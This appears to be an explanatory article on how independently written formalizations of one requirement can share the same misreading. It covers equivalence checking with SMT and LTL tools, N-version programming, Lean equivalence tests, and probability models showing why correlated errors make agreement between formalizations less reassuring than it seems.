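# Shared misreadings among independently written formalizations of one requirement

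## Writing one requirement in logic twice and comparing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program or a circuit, meets its requirements. A requirement usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language. A person, or increasingly a language model, then translates it into a formula, in a logic or a specification language, that specifies which behaviours are acceptable. Because the translation can be wrong, one safeguard is to have two or more translators work independently on the same sentence and then check by machine whether their formulas mean the same thing.

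A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must or must not do. Its *intended meaning* is what the person who stated it wanted, whether or not the words express it. A *formalization* is a translation of the requirement into a language with exact meaning, and a *formalizer* is the human or machine that writes one. The *source text* is the document or sentence the formalizer works from. A *misreading* is a formalization whose meaning differs from the intended meaning, so a formalizer can follow the source text exactly and still produce a misreading.

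Two formalizations can look quite different and mean the same. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), a paper on machine translation into logic, lists names, syntactic structure and level of abstraction among the things that may vary. Comparing the formulas as text therefore doesn't show whether they mean the same. An *equivalence check* tests whether two formalizations allow exactly the same behaviours. If they do not, the check can return a *distinguishing case*, a behaviour that one formalization allows and the other forbids. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give the example of a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C for the fluid in a dialysis machine. One formalization excludes both ends of the range, another includes both, and another excludes 33°C but includes 40°C. The solver, a program that searches for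 values satisfying a formula, returns 33°C and 40°C as the points of disagreement.

### What a proof leaves untouched

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, separates specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. A proof connects the system to the formula, and no step of it refers to the English sentence or the person who wrote it. If the formula misreads the sentence, the proof is still valid, but it establishes that the system does the wrong thing. Hall and Eiers worry about this in medical devices, where a translator may silently choose one of several readings and verification then succeeds against the wrong specification.

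Even crude errors can escape notice. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that should return the common elements of two lists. It had two conditions: every element of the result appears in both inputs, and the result contains no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it omitted the condition that every common element must appear in the result. A program that always returns the empty list would therefore pass. *claimcheck* (2026) has a similar example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A program can satisfy the contract by returning zero, even though the contract keeps every word of its requirement.

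The same gap matters for proposals to prove AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees. Their scheme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They count the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the basic reasons to worry about advanced AI, and they concede that a word like "harm" is vague and hard to formalize. They also suggest that AI systems could generate distinguishing cases, which are examples where two candidate specifications differ, regardless of how the candidates were produced.

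ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme on AI-assisted proof. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's director, Ammann, expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann wants tools that help people audit both by raising edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme thesis describes the problem that independent formalization addresses, but does not propose that method.

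### The relief valve

Suppose a process engineer writes, "The relief valve shall open when the pressure exceeds 8 bar for 5 seconds." Two formalizers are given only this sentence.

On reading A, the pressure must stay above 8 bar for 5 seconds in a row. On reading B, the seconds above 8 bar must total 5, with or without breaks. Suppose the pressure rises above 8 bar for 3 seconds, dips to 7 bar for one second, then rises above 8 bar for 3 more seconds. The longest unbroken stretch is 3 seconds and the total is 6, so if the valve stays shut throughout, reading A allows the behaviour and reading B forbids it. An equivalence check can reveal this kind of difference in meaning, called a *split reading*. When shown the example, the engineer easily answers that the requirement means 5 seconds in a row.

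The engineer also meant that the valve should open *only* under that condition. A relief valve that opens at 2 bar vents the vessel for no reason, which is so obvious to anyone who works with pressure vessels that nobody thought to write it down. The sentence gives a condition under which the valve must be open but none under which it must stay shut, and neither formalizer adds one. Both formulas therefore allow the valve to open at 2 bar. A controller that opens the valve at start-up and never closes it satisfies both, much as the empty list satisfied the specification for common elements.

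Such omissions are probably the norm. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, which describes a checking feature in a coding tool, says people leave domain knowledge unwritten because everyone in the field already has it, and calls this implicit knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements. Its examples are facts about the domain, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it, but people leave out "only then" for the same reason.

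A *fault* is a mistake in a program or formula. The valve formula's fault is that it omits "only then". A *failure* is a wrong result that a fault causes on a particular input. The input to a formula is a behaviour, which the formula either allows or forbids, so the valve formula fails when it allows an opening at 2 bar.

### Four outcomes for two formalizers

With two formalizers there are four possible outcomes. In the table, "A" and "B" stand for the readings as written, without "only then".

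| Outcome | One formalizer writes | The other writes | Result of the equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | A, and only then | A, and only then | Equivalent |
| One wrong | A, and only then | A | Different: the valve opens at 2 bar |
| Wrong in different ways | A | B | Different: two 3-second bursts, valve stays shut |
| Wrong in the same way | A | A | Equivalent |

Comparison gives the same output when both formalizers are right as when both are wrong in the same way. The last row is a *shared misreading*, in which two or more formalizations have the same wrong meaning. It is the only kind of error in the table that comparison cannot detect, and better solvers would not help. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why using sets in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. The meaning of a formula is the set of behaviours it admits, and the meaning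 of an English requirement is the set that its user intends. A machine can compare two formulas' sets with each other but not with the intended set, because only the user knows what is in it.

A formula can be too permissive, admitting behaviours the user would reject, too strict, rejecting behaviours the user would accept, or both. The usual technical terms are "sound" and "complete", but the literature uses them inconsistently. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits nothing unintended, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing valid. Reading A is too permissive because it lets the valve open at 2 bar. Reading B has the same flaw and is also too strict, because it forbids the valve from staying shut through two short bursts of pressure.

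Two formalizations in the row "wrong in different ways" can still share an error. A formalization gives one of two verdicts on any behaviour, so two formalizations that are both wrong about a behaviour must agree on it. Readings A and B differ only on behaviours that exactly one of them gets wrong, such as the two short bursts. Both are wrong about the opening at 2 bar, which is a *coincident failure*, and no distinguishing case will show them disagreeing about it.

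The engineer then looks at the two bursts and chooses reading A. The formalizer who wrote B corrects the formula, the team runs the check again, and it now reports equivalence. The comparison has led the team to fix a real error, but "only then" is still missing from both formulas. They are now wrong in the same way instead of in different ways, and the team may well trust them more than before.

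In the row "one wrong", the check shows that the formalizations differ but not which one is wrong. The formalizer who wrote "only then" added something that is not in the sentence. A reviewer who settles the dispute by rereading the source text could reasonably remove the addition, leaving both formalizations with the same error. The question has to go to the engineer. A difference also doesn't by itself show that the text is ambiguous, because one formalizer may simply have slipped. Kiro allows for this with machine translations, where divergence can reflect either real ambiguity in the sentence or confusion in the model.

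Kiro treats a requirement as unambiguous if two independent readers would formalize it in the same way. If both readers of the valve sentence wrote reading A, the sentence would pass. That seems acceptable as a definition of "unambiguous", as long as nobody takes it as a definition of "right". Kiro lists incompleteness, where a requirement leaves behaviour open for whole regions of the possible inputs, as a separate defect and looks for it in other ways. One way is to pick a behaviour that the specification currently allows and ask the user whether it should be allowed. If the tool happens to ask about an open valve at 2 bar, the question can expose the missing "only then" with just one formalization, because the user knows what the requirement was meant to say.

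### The precedent in N-version programming

Doing work twice to guard against error is a much older idea than formal verification. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to Dionysius Lardner. Lardner wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1834 that the surest check on a computation was to give it to separate and independent computers (who were then people), and that the check was even more decisive if they used different methods.

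In software the idea became *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs or votes on them. Avizienis began the work at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975 under the name "redundant programming" and renamed it within two years. Liming Chen and Avizienis described the method in a 1978 conference paper. Engineers already used duplicate hardware to survive random physical breakdowns. Duplicating a program doesn't protect against its bugs, because the copy contains them too, so different people must write each version.

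How the system uses the outputs depends on how many versions there are. With three or more, it can vote, taking the majority's output as correct and carrying on. With two, it can detect a disagreement but not settle it, so it needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples from service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew had to use backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

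When formalizations of one requirement disagree, voting selects the majority reading, while comparison reports the disagreement, which is usually more useful. If two of three formalizers write reading B and the other writes reading A, a vote returns B and discards the only evidence of a problem, whereas a comparison shows the engineer the two bursts of pressure. An aircraft in flight may need an output at once and cannot stop to ask, but a team translating a requirement can generally wait until the engineer is back at work. Neither method helps when every formalizer has the same misreading, because the vote then selects it and the comparison finds no disagreement.

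N-version programming also differs from independent formalization in that it takes a specification for granted. The programming teams all start from the same one, which Avizienis calls the "hard core" of the approach because its ambiguities and omissions are likely to lead otherwise independent teams to related faults. The specification is a *common cause*, something that leads several people into the same error. Avizienis names others, such as flaws in the teams' training or manuals and bugs in a shared compiler.

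One remedy is to duplicate the specification too. Knight and Leveson report that C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two independent specifications written in a formal language and checked them mathematically for consistency before any programming began, so that they could repair specification faults first. In another experiment, John Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, and Knight and Leveson judged the independence to be "syntactic only". By 1990 Avizienis was recommending what was in effect independent formalization, with two specifications written independently in two formal languages and then compared. This, he argued, should make specifications more dependable than was then possible.

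Two specifications of one requirement can still share an error because both derive from the same statement of what the users want. If "only then" is absent from that statement, it will most likely be absent from both specifications. Knight and Leveson point to two early experiments on programs in which the investigators took the outputs as correct whenever two versions agreed and made no separate check, so common errors could have gone unnoticed. Knight and Leveson did check the outputs in their own experiment, and found that versions failed together substantially more often than they would if failures were independent.

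## How two formalizations are checked for equivalence

Formulas are easier to compare than programs, because a solver can consider every possible input at once. Comparing two programs requires running them, and the comparison covers only the inputs tried.

Hall and Eiers use this kind of check on safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One of their examples is a rule that an alarm must activate if a bolus (an extra dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. Each formalizer gets the same list of variables. Here these are `bolus_active` and `alarm_active`, which are true or false, and `volume`, which is a real number. The check also uses *domain assumptions*, background facts such as that flow rates are never negative. Call these C. Suppose one formalizer writes formula F, which requires the alarm when the volume is more than 400, and another slips and writes G, which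 requires it when the volume is at least 400. The solver then answers two queries:

- Can C, F and "not G" all be true together?
- Can C, G and "not F" all be true together?

If neither query has a solution, F and G allow the same behaviours, at least among those that satisfy C. If either query has a solution, that solution is a distinguishing case. In this example, "not G" means an active bolus, a volume of at least 400 mL and a silent alarm. F permits a silent alarm during a bolus only up to 400 mL, so the solver returns 400 mL for "F and not G", the only volume that fits both conditions. The query "G and not F" has no solution, because any behaviour that breaks F has a silent alarm above 400 mL, which G also forbids. G is therefore the stricter formula.

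Hall and Eiers run these queries through Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver treats a query as built from basic claims, such as "`volume` is more than 400", and searches for a combination of true and false claims that makes the whole query true. A separate arithmetic procedure checks whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, as when `volume` would have to be both more than 400 and less than 400, the solver tries another. It returns "satisfiable" with a set of values, or "unsatisfiable" once it has ruled out every combination.

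Sometimes a solver query ends with neither a distinguishing case nor a proof that none exists. Hall and Eiers keep to true-or-false variables and linear arithmetic over real numbers, where a solver can always reach an answer given enough time and memory. If the formulas multiply integer variables together, no algorithm can settle every query, and the solver may report "unknown" or reach its time limit. Neither result is evidence of equivalence. Suppose "F and not G" is unsatisfiable and "G and not F" times out. This shows that G allows everything F allows, but G may allow more. A tool that records the timeout as "no difference found" is reporting an agreement that nobody has established. A distinguishing case from either query proves a difference, however the other query ends.

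### The valve, second by second

The alarm rule concerns a single moment, but the rule that the relief valve "shall open when the pressure exceeds 8 bar for 5 seconds" requires a logic that can describe a stretch of time. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a set of traces, each recording one run of a system as an infinite sequence of steps. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a paper on accessibility testing, gives the example of a stoplight whose red and green lights alternate forever. LTL adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to "and", "or" and "not".

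Take one step per second. Let "high" mean that the pressure is above 8 bar in that second, and "shut" that the valve is shut. Each reading of the valve sentence then forbids one pattern:

```
A: never (high, next high, next high, next high, next high-and-shut)
B: never (high, later high, later high, later high, later high-and-shut)
```

"Next" means in the following second, and "later" means in some later second, which in LTL is "next" followed by "eventually". Reading A requires the valve to be open in the fifth of five consecutive high seconds, while reading B requires it to be open in any high second that comes after at least four others, consecutive or not.

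The formulas differ by one word, repeated four times, and that makes the relation between them easy to see. The next second is also a later second, so any trace that contains A's forbidden pattern contains B's as well. B therefore entails A, and the query "B and not A" is unsatisfiable. The query "A and not B" has solutions, and this is one of them, with the valve shut throughout:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
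|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 8 bar | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High seconds in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| High seconds in total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A requires an open valve | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| B requires an open valve | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The solver could equally have put the dip at second 2, 3 or 5. No shorter case exists, because reaching a total of 5 in five seconds requires every second to count, so A and B agree on all traces of up to five seconds. Some tools examine traces only up to a fixed length. A tool with a five-second limit would report that A and B are equivalent, which is true only within that limit.

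Other tools cover traces of unlimited length. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL and uses a software library called Spot to check equivalence over such traces. Spot turns a formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace and accepts or rejects it. As before, the tool checks whether any trace satisfies "F and not G" and whether any satisfies "G and not F", this time by testing whether each formula's automaton accepts a trace. If an automaton accepts any trace, it accepts one that ends in a repeating loop, so the tool can write that trace down in full. For the valve, that could be the six seconds in the table followed by low pressure and a shut valve forever. Anyone can compare two formulas in Spot's web application, which returns traces that distinguish them, as *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026)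 explains.

When no such trace exists, some checkers show why. The checker in *LTLGuard* (2026) returns an unsatisfiable core, a part of the query that is contradictory by itself. Equivalence in LTL can always be decided in principle, but the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so a tool may run out of time or memory.

If both formalizers write A, the query becomes "A and not A", which no trace satisfies, so the check passes. A valve that is always open satisfies both copies, because A forbids only a pattern in which the valve is shut. A formula E could supply the missing "only then" by adding that the valve is open only in a second that completes at least five high seconds in a row. This is partly a guess, because the requirement leaves out when the valve may close again. The query "A and not E" would return a trace in which the valve is open at second 1, but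 nobody can run it because nobody has written E.

Screening out suspicious formulas doesn't help here either. *NeuroNL2LTL* checks for formulas that every trace satisfies or that none does, since these usually mean the translation failed. Formula A passes this check because a valve that stays shut through five high seconds violates it and a valve that is always open satisfies it.

### Who chooses the variables

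The two valve formulas could be compared only because both used the words "high" and "shut" with the same meanings. As Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a formula shows which symbols it uses but not what they stand for. Renaming `Cube` to `P1` throughout keeps the logic the same but removes the hint about the meaning. They therefore distinguish the *signature*, which lists the symbols, from the *labelling*, which gives each symbol's meaning in words.

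Even careful formalizers choose different symbols for the same sentence. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". One formalization uses a relation `Passed` between students and exams, another uses a single property of students, `PassedSomeExam`, and a third adds grades and requires a sufficient one. All three may be acceptable, but a solver that compares them directly treats `Passed` and `PassedSomeExam` as unrelated symbols, so it will find a difference that comes from the choice of symbols rather than from how anyone read the sentence.

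One solution is to map one vocabulary onto the other after the formalizers have finished. For example, someone adds the assumption that `PassedSomeExam` holds of a student exactly when there is an exam that the student passed, which makes the first two formalizations equivalent. But the mapping is also a small formalization, and it can be wrong. If one valve formula uses "high" and the other a pressure in bar, a mapping that defines "high" as "at least 8" instead of "more than 8" creates a false difference at exactly 8 bar. Automatic mapping is less reliable still. Some researchers match symbols by how similar their names look, which Brunello and colleagues call fragile because two names can mean the same thing and one name can mean two things.

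One recommendation is to give every formalizer the same signature and labelling in advance, then test the results for logical equivalence. This suits scoring a translator against a known correct answer, where differences in naming don't matter. It has a drawback for catching misreadings, because whoever writes the signature and labelling has already interpreted part of the requirement.

Suppose the valve's variable list includes a timer, `time_above_8`. If its description is "seconds since the pressure last rose above 8 bar", both formalizers will probably write that the valve opens when the timer reaches 5, which is reading A. If the description is "total seconds above 8 bar", both will probably write the same formula, but it will mean reading B. Without the timer, they might have chosen different readings, and the engineer would have seen the two bursts of pressure. With the second description,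 they agree on the wrong reading and the check passes.

Hall and Eiers put a fixed list of 85 variables into every prompt because all 64 requirements must fit together in one model. The variables describe the machine's state at one moment, so a formalizer can express a duration only if the list contains a timer. In their alarm example, the requirement refers to "infused volume" and the list includes a variable described as "Volume (mL)". This could mean the volume of this bolus or of the whole treatment, but the list has only one volume, so two formalizations cannot differ on this point.

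The exam sentence has the same problem. It can mean that each student passed some exam, or that there is one exam that every student passed. Two formalizers can disagree about this if they are given the relation `Passed`, but not if they are given only `PassedSomeExam`, which cannot express the second reading. Brunello and colleagues found no existing work that explicitly evaluates the quality of a signature, so this part of the interpretation mostly goes unchecked. Letting formalizers choose their own variables would expose more of these choices, but someone would then have to map the variables of one formalization to those of the other.

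### What the assumptions do to the answer

Both queries include the domain assumptions C. Adding an assumption can only remove distinguishing cases, so a missing assumption can create false differences, and one that is false or too strong can hide real ones.

A missing assumption is usually a minor problem. Suppose one formalizer writes "no flow" as a flow rate equal to zero and the other as a flow rate of zero or less. Unless C states that flow rates are never negative, the solver will return a flow of −1 as a distinguishing case. An engineer can see immediately that a negative flow is impossible, so the team adds the assumption and reruns the check.

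An assumption that is too strong does more harm, because the check produces no counterexample to reveal the mistake. Someone thinking of a sealed vessel might add the assumption that the pressure, once above 8 bar, stays there. The pressure then never dips between high seconds, so readings A and B forbid the same traces and the check reports that they are equivalent. But the assumption is false once the valve opens and lowers the pressure.

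Other requirements can have the same effect if a team assumes them while comparing formalizations. Hall and Eiers found a requirement about what must happen when the pressure in the dialysis patient's return line (the venous pressure) falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so the low-pressure condition never arises if that requirement is met. If a team assumed the second requirement while comparing two formalizations of the first, it would find them equivalent even if one required an alarm and the other forbade it. Hall and Eiers avoid this by comparing formalizations under the background facts alone, where the low-pressure condition can occur.

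If the assumptions in C contradict each other, every pair of formulas is equivalent under C, because no behaviour is left on which they could differ. It is therefore worth using the solver to check that C is satisfiable before running any other query.

### Two specifications for a nuclear plant

Engineers compared independently written specifications well before SMT solvers became common. In *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software* (1981), Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues describe pilot software they built with typical features of nuclear power plant safety protection software. They compared its two independent specifications by symbolic execution.

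Symbolic execution runs a program or an executable specification with symbols in place of numbers, such as a pressure of x instead of 9. At each branch it follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each, such as "x is more than 8". The result is a list of paths, each with a condition on the inputs and an output expressed in symbols. To compare two specifications, one can search these paths for a distinguishing case, which is an input that satisfies the condition of one path from each specification but gives different outputs.

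The comparison came before any programming, as Knight and Leveson note, when an ambiguity can be resolved by discussion instead of by rewriting code. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also validated the specifications against the functional requirements and checked them for consistency and integrity. The validation step matters most for shared misreadings because it compares each specification with the requirements rather than with the other specification, although an omission in the requirements themselves will go undetected here too.

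### Equivalence in proof assistants

Mathematicians have the same translation problem when they use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Much of the recent work on automatic equivalence tests comes from their field. Researchers compare a machine-written statement with a reference formalization, usually one that people have written or checked, by trying to prove each from the other.

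Two logically equivalent formulas about a valve share a meaning, because each is true of some behaviours and false of others. Logical equivalence is a poor test for theorems, however, since any two true statements are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's library proves both, so a prover can derive either from the other by ignoring its premise. A test therefore has to restrict the proofs it accepts, and the difficulty is deciding which ones to allow.

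Lean's built-in notion of sameness, *definitional equality*, covers whatever follows from unfolding definitions and computing. This is too strict for comparing formalizations. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not. The paper proposes Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence (BEq) instead. BEq assumes one statement and asks a language model to derive the other from it using only eleven kinds of proof step, then does the same in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, two statements about finite groups differ only in whether they describe the number of elements as even or as having remainder 0 when divided by 2. BEq converts one condition into the other and applies the assumed statement. On 200 pairs that experts had labelled, BEq was right about 90.5%.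 All 19 errors were equivalent pairs that it failed to recognise, so every pair it accepted was equivalent.

BEq+, from *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), replaces the language model with a fixed sequence of proof strategies, so it runs on an ordinary processor and gives reproducible results. To derive each statement from the other, it first tries a direct derivation, then tries to match the two conclusions and derive one statement's assumptions from the other's, and finally tries to use the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate step. Poiroux and colleagues tested it on 3,752 pairs, each containing a reference formalization and a machine-written candidate. Of the candidates BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the candidates that people had judged correct.

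Some of those misses arose because the human judges had compared each candidate with the English statement rather than with the reference. Li and colleagues reviewed 471 candidates labelled correct and judged that 102 were not equivalent to their reference. With the labels changed, the share of equivalent pairs that BEq+ recognised rose from 48.8% to 61.8%, which still left nearly four in ten unrecognised. The 61.8% may be slightly too high, since 88 of the 102 came up for review because Li and colleagues' own tools had failed to confirm them, although a person made each final decision.

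More computing time does little to help a proof search recognise equivalent pairs. Li and colleagues built a search that recognised 65.4% of 407 equivalent pairs, and giving it almost nine times the processor time added at most three pairs. Many of the missed pairs needed a kind of step that the search cannot take, such as constructing a new mathematical object. A failed proof is therefore much weaker evidence of a difference than a solver's "satisfiable", because it comes with no distinguishing case and may reflect only the limits of the search. A team that treated every failure as a split reading would spend much of its time looking for ambiguities that aren't there.

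Stronger provers find more of the missing proofs, but they also find more proofs that don't use the premise. Li and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol write proofs for 104 pairs that were not equivalent. Under two of four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for more than 40 of them. BEq+ makes similar errors on a smaller scale. In one case, the reference theorem stated that two disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate concluded only that the sets are disjoint, which it had already assumed. BEq+ accepted the pair because Lean's library could prove each statement without making real use of the other. Li and colleagues propose letting any prover write the proof, then checking whether it makes real use of the premise. With the best prompt, this method accepted 81.1% of the equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones.

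It also helps to treat the two directions of proof separately. *AIProver* (2026), which uses BEq+ in training a system that formalizes research mathematics, gives half credit when a proof exists in only one direction, because the candidate is then provably weaker or stronger than the reference rather than unrelated to it. For two formalizations of a requirement, this distinguishes cases where one writer left out a condition from cases where the writers read the sentence differently.

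All these tests treat the reference formalization as correct, but it often isn't. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference formalizations in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate mathematics exercises. A candidate that has the same mistake as its reference passes every one of these tests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test.

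## How much agreement proves when errors are correlated

When two formalizations agree, an equivalence check doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong in the same way. One can calculate the odds of each from how often formalizers err and how often their errors coincide.

Take two formalizers who each misread a requirement with probability 0.1. Assume that they err independently and that, when both err, they choose the same wrong reading half the time. They can then agree in two ways:

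- Both are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- Both choose the same wrong reading, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

They agree with probability 0.815, and an agreed formalization is wrong with probability 0.005 / 0.815, or about 0.6%. A single formalizer would be wrong 10% of the time, so agreement cuts the risk about sixteenfold.

Now suppose both formalizers misread the source text in the same way with probability 0.05, as happens with the valve sentence because it omits "only then". If each formalizer's total error rate stays at 0.1, independent slips must account for the other 0.05. These slips can occur only in the remaining 95% of cases, so each formalizer slips in those cases with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.

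```
both right:                 0.95 × 0.947 × 0.947        = 0.853
text misleads both:                                       0.050
both make the same slip:    0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.5  = 0.001
```

An agreed formalization is now wrong with probability 0.051 / 0.904, or about 5.7%. This is nine times as often as before, even though each formalizer is just as accurate. The formalizers also agree more often, in 90.4% of cases instead of 81.5%, so a team that took a high rate of agreement as a sign of quality would trust the agreed formalizations more when they are less reliable.

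The guess that independent errors match half the time makes little difference once there is a common cause. The figure would be 5.5% if they never matched and 5.8% if they always did. Arlat and colleagues (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, assume that independent faults cause distinct errors, which never match, while related faults, such as those from a common specification, cause similar ones. When three versions vote, independent faults can then leave no majority, which the system detects. Undetected wrong results come from related faults or from the voter itself.

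If all errors are independent, agreement among three formalizers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With the misleading text, it is wrong about 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than agreement between two. The rate rises because, in this simple model, the third formalizer's slips occasionally break up a correct agreement but never a wrong one.

In Condorcet's classical jury model, the probability that a majority of competent, independent jurors is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually judge from the same evidence, which is a common cause of all their votes. Adding jurors then gives a better reading of the evidence, but it cannot correct evidence that misleads. Formalizers who all work from one source text are in the same position.

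### Easy sentences and hard ones

So far we have assumed that the text misleads either both formalizers or neither. Most hard sentences probably mislead only some readers, and this alone is enough to make errors coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine a population of programmers and define θ(*x*) as the proportion whose programs fail on input *x*. Later writers call θ(*x*) the *difficulty* of the input.

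Pick two programs from this population at random and independently. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives the mean of θ². By the definition of variance,

```
mean of θ²  =  (mean of θ)²  +  variance of θ
```

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never communicate will therefore, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson found in their experiment.

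The same arithmetic applies to requirements. Suppose a document has 90 easy sentences and 10 hard ones, and each formalizer has a 1% chance of misreading an easy sentence and a 50% chance of misreading a hard one.

| Formalizers who all misread the sentence | Easy sentence | Hard sentence | Average over all 100 | Independence would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.35% |
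| Three | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.02% |

Two formalizers misread the same sentence about seven times as often as independence predicts, and nearly all of these joint errors fall on the ten hard sentences. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that one version's failure suggests that the input was difficult, which raises the probability that the other failed too. In the example, a formalizer has a 5.9% chance of misreading a randomly chosen sentence, but the chance rises to about 43% if the other formalizer has misread it.

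The correlation between errors depends on how much the difficulty varies, and a low error rate does not guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the condition chosen at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and both land tails with probability 0.26, barely above the 0.25 that independence predicts. The formalizers err far less often than these coins land tails, but their errors are much more concentrated.

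### The limit on adding formalizers

If errors were independent, adding a third formalizer would reduce joint errors about seventeenfold. In the example, it only halves them, from 2.5% to 1.25%, because each new formalizer has an even chance of also misreading a hard sentence. A fourth would halve them again.

Even that depends on how misreadings are spread across the hard sentences. Suppose instead that everyone misreads the same five of them and nobody misreads the other five. One formalizer's average error is still 5.9%, but the joint error is now 5% for two, three or fifty formalizers. The omission in the valve sentence may well belong with the five that everyone misreads. Individual formalizers' error rates cannot distinguish the two cases, since they are the same in both.

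Eckhardt and Lee show that correlated errors can greatly increase the number of versions needed, even when no input is very difficult. In one hypothetical population, programs fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but takes seventeen under their model.

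Adding versions can also make a vote less reliable. If 60% of formalizers misread a sentence in the same way, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee construct a population in which seven versions work best, because with more, the losses on inputs that most programs get wrong outweigh the gains on the rest. Comparing the formalizations works better than voting on the same sentence, because it misses the error only if everyone misreads, which happens 22% of the time with three formalizers and 8% with five.

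All these figures are averages over the pairs or groups that could be drawn from a population. Two particular formalizers may have no errors in common. Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses would not show that a coin is biased. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the averages can help a team decide whether to use several versions, but cannot certify the particular versions it has.

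### When formalizers find different sentences hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population, so whatever is difficult for one is equally difficult for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They let the versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, and give each method its own difficulty function. If these are θ_A and θ_B, then

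```
mean of θ_A × θ_B  =  (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B)  +  covariance of θ_A and θ_B
```

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two groups of formalizers work on the 100 sentences. Each group finds ten of them hard, and misreads those 50% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. The joint error then depends on how many hard sentences the two groups have in common.

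| Sentences hard for both groups | Both formalizers misread | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | positive |
| 5 | 1.3% | positive |
| 1 | 0.35% | zero |
| 0 | 0.11% | negative |

If each group's ten hard sentences were picked at random from the hundred, the two sets would share one sentence on average, which gives exactly the independence figure. The groups could do better only if their hard sentences overlapped less than chance predicts, which is unlikely when both read the same text.

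Negative covariance can occur, though. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes faults that affected similar functions in two programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. One program failed only by wrongly producing a 1 and the other only by wrongly producing a 0, so they could never fail on the same input. Likewise, if one formalization is only ever too strict and another only ever too permissive, they are never both wrong about the same behaviour, and a check that runs to completion will expose every error in either.

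Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system in advance. They do think methods are likely to differ somewhat, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's result the pessimistic extreme for versions of equal quality. Pairs of unequal quality can do worse. A formalizer who misreads half of all sentences at random has zero covariance with anyone, but pairing that person with an ordinary formalizer from the example gives a joint error of nearly 3%, which is higher than for two ordinary formalizers.

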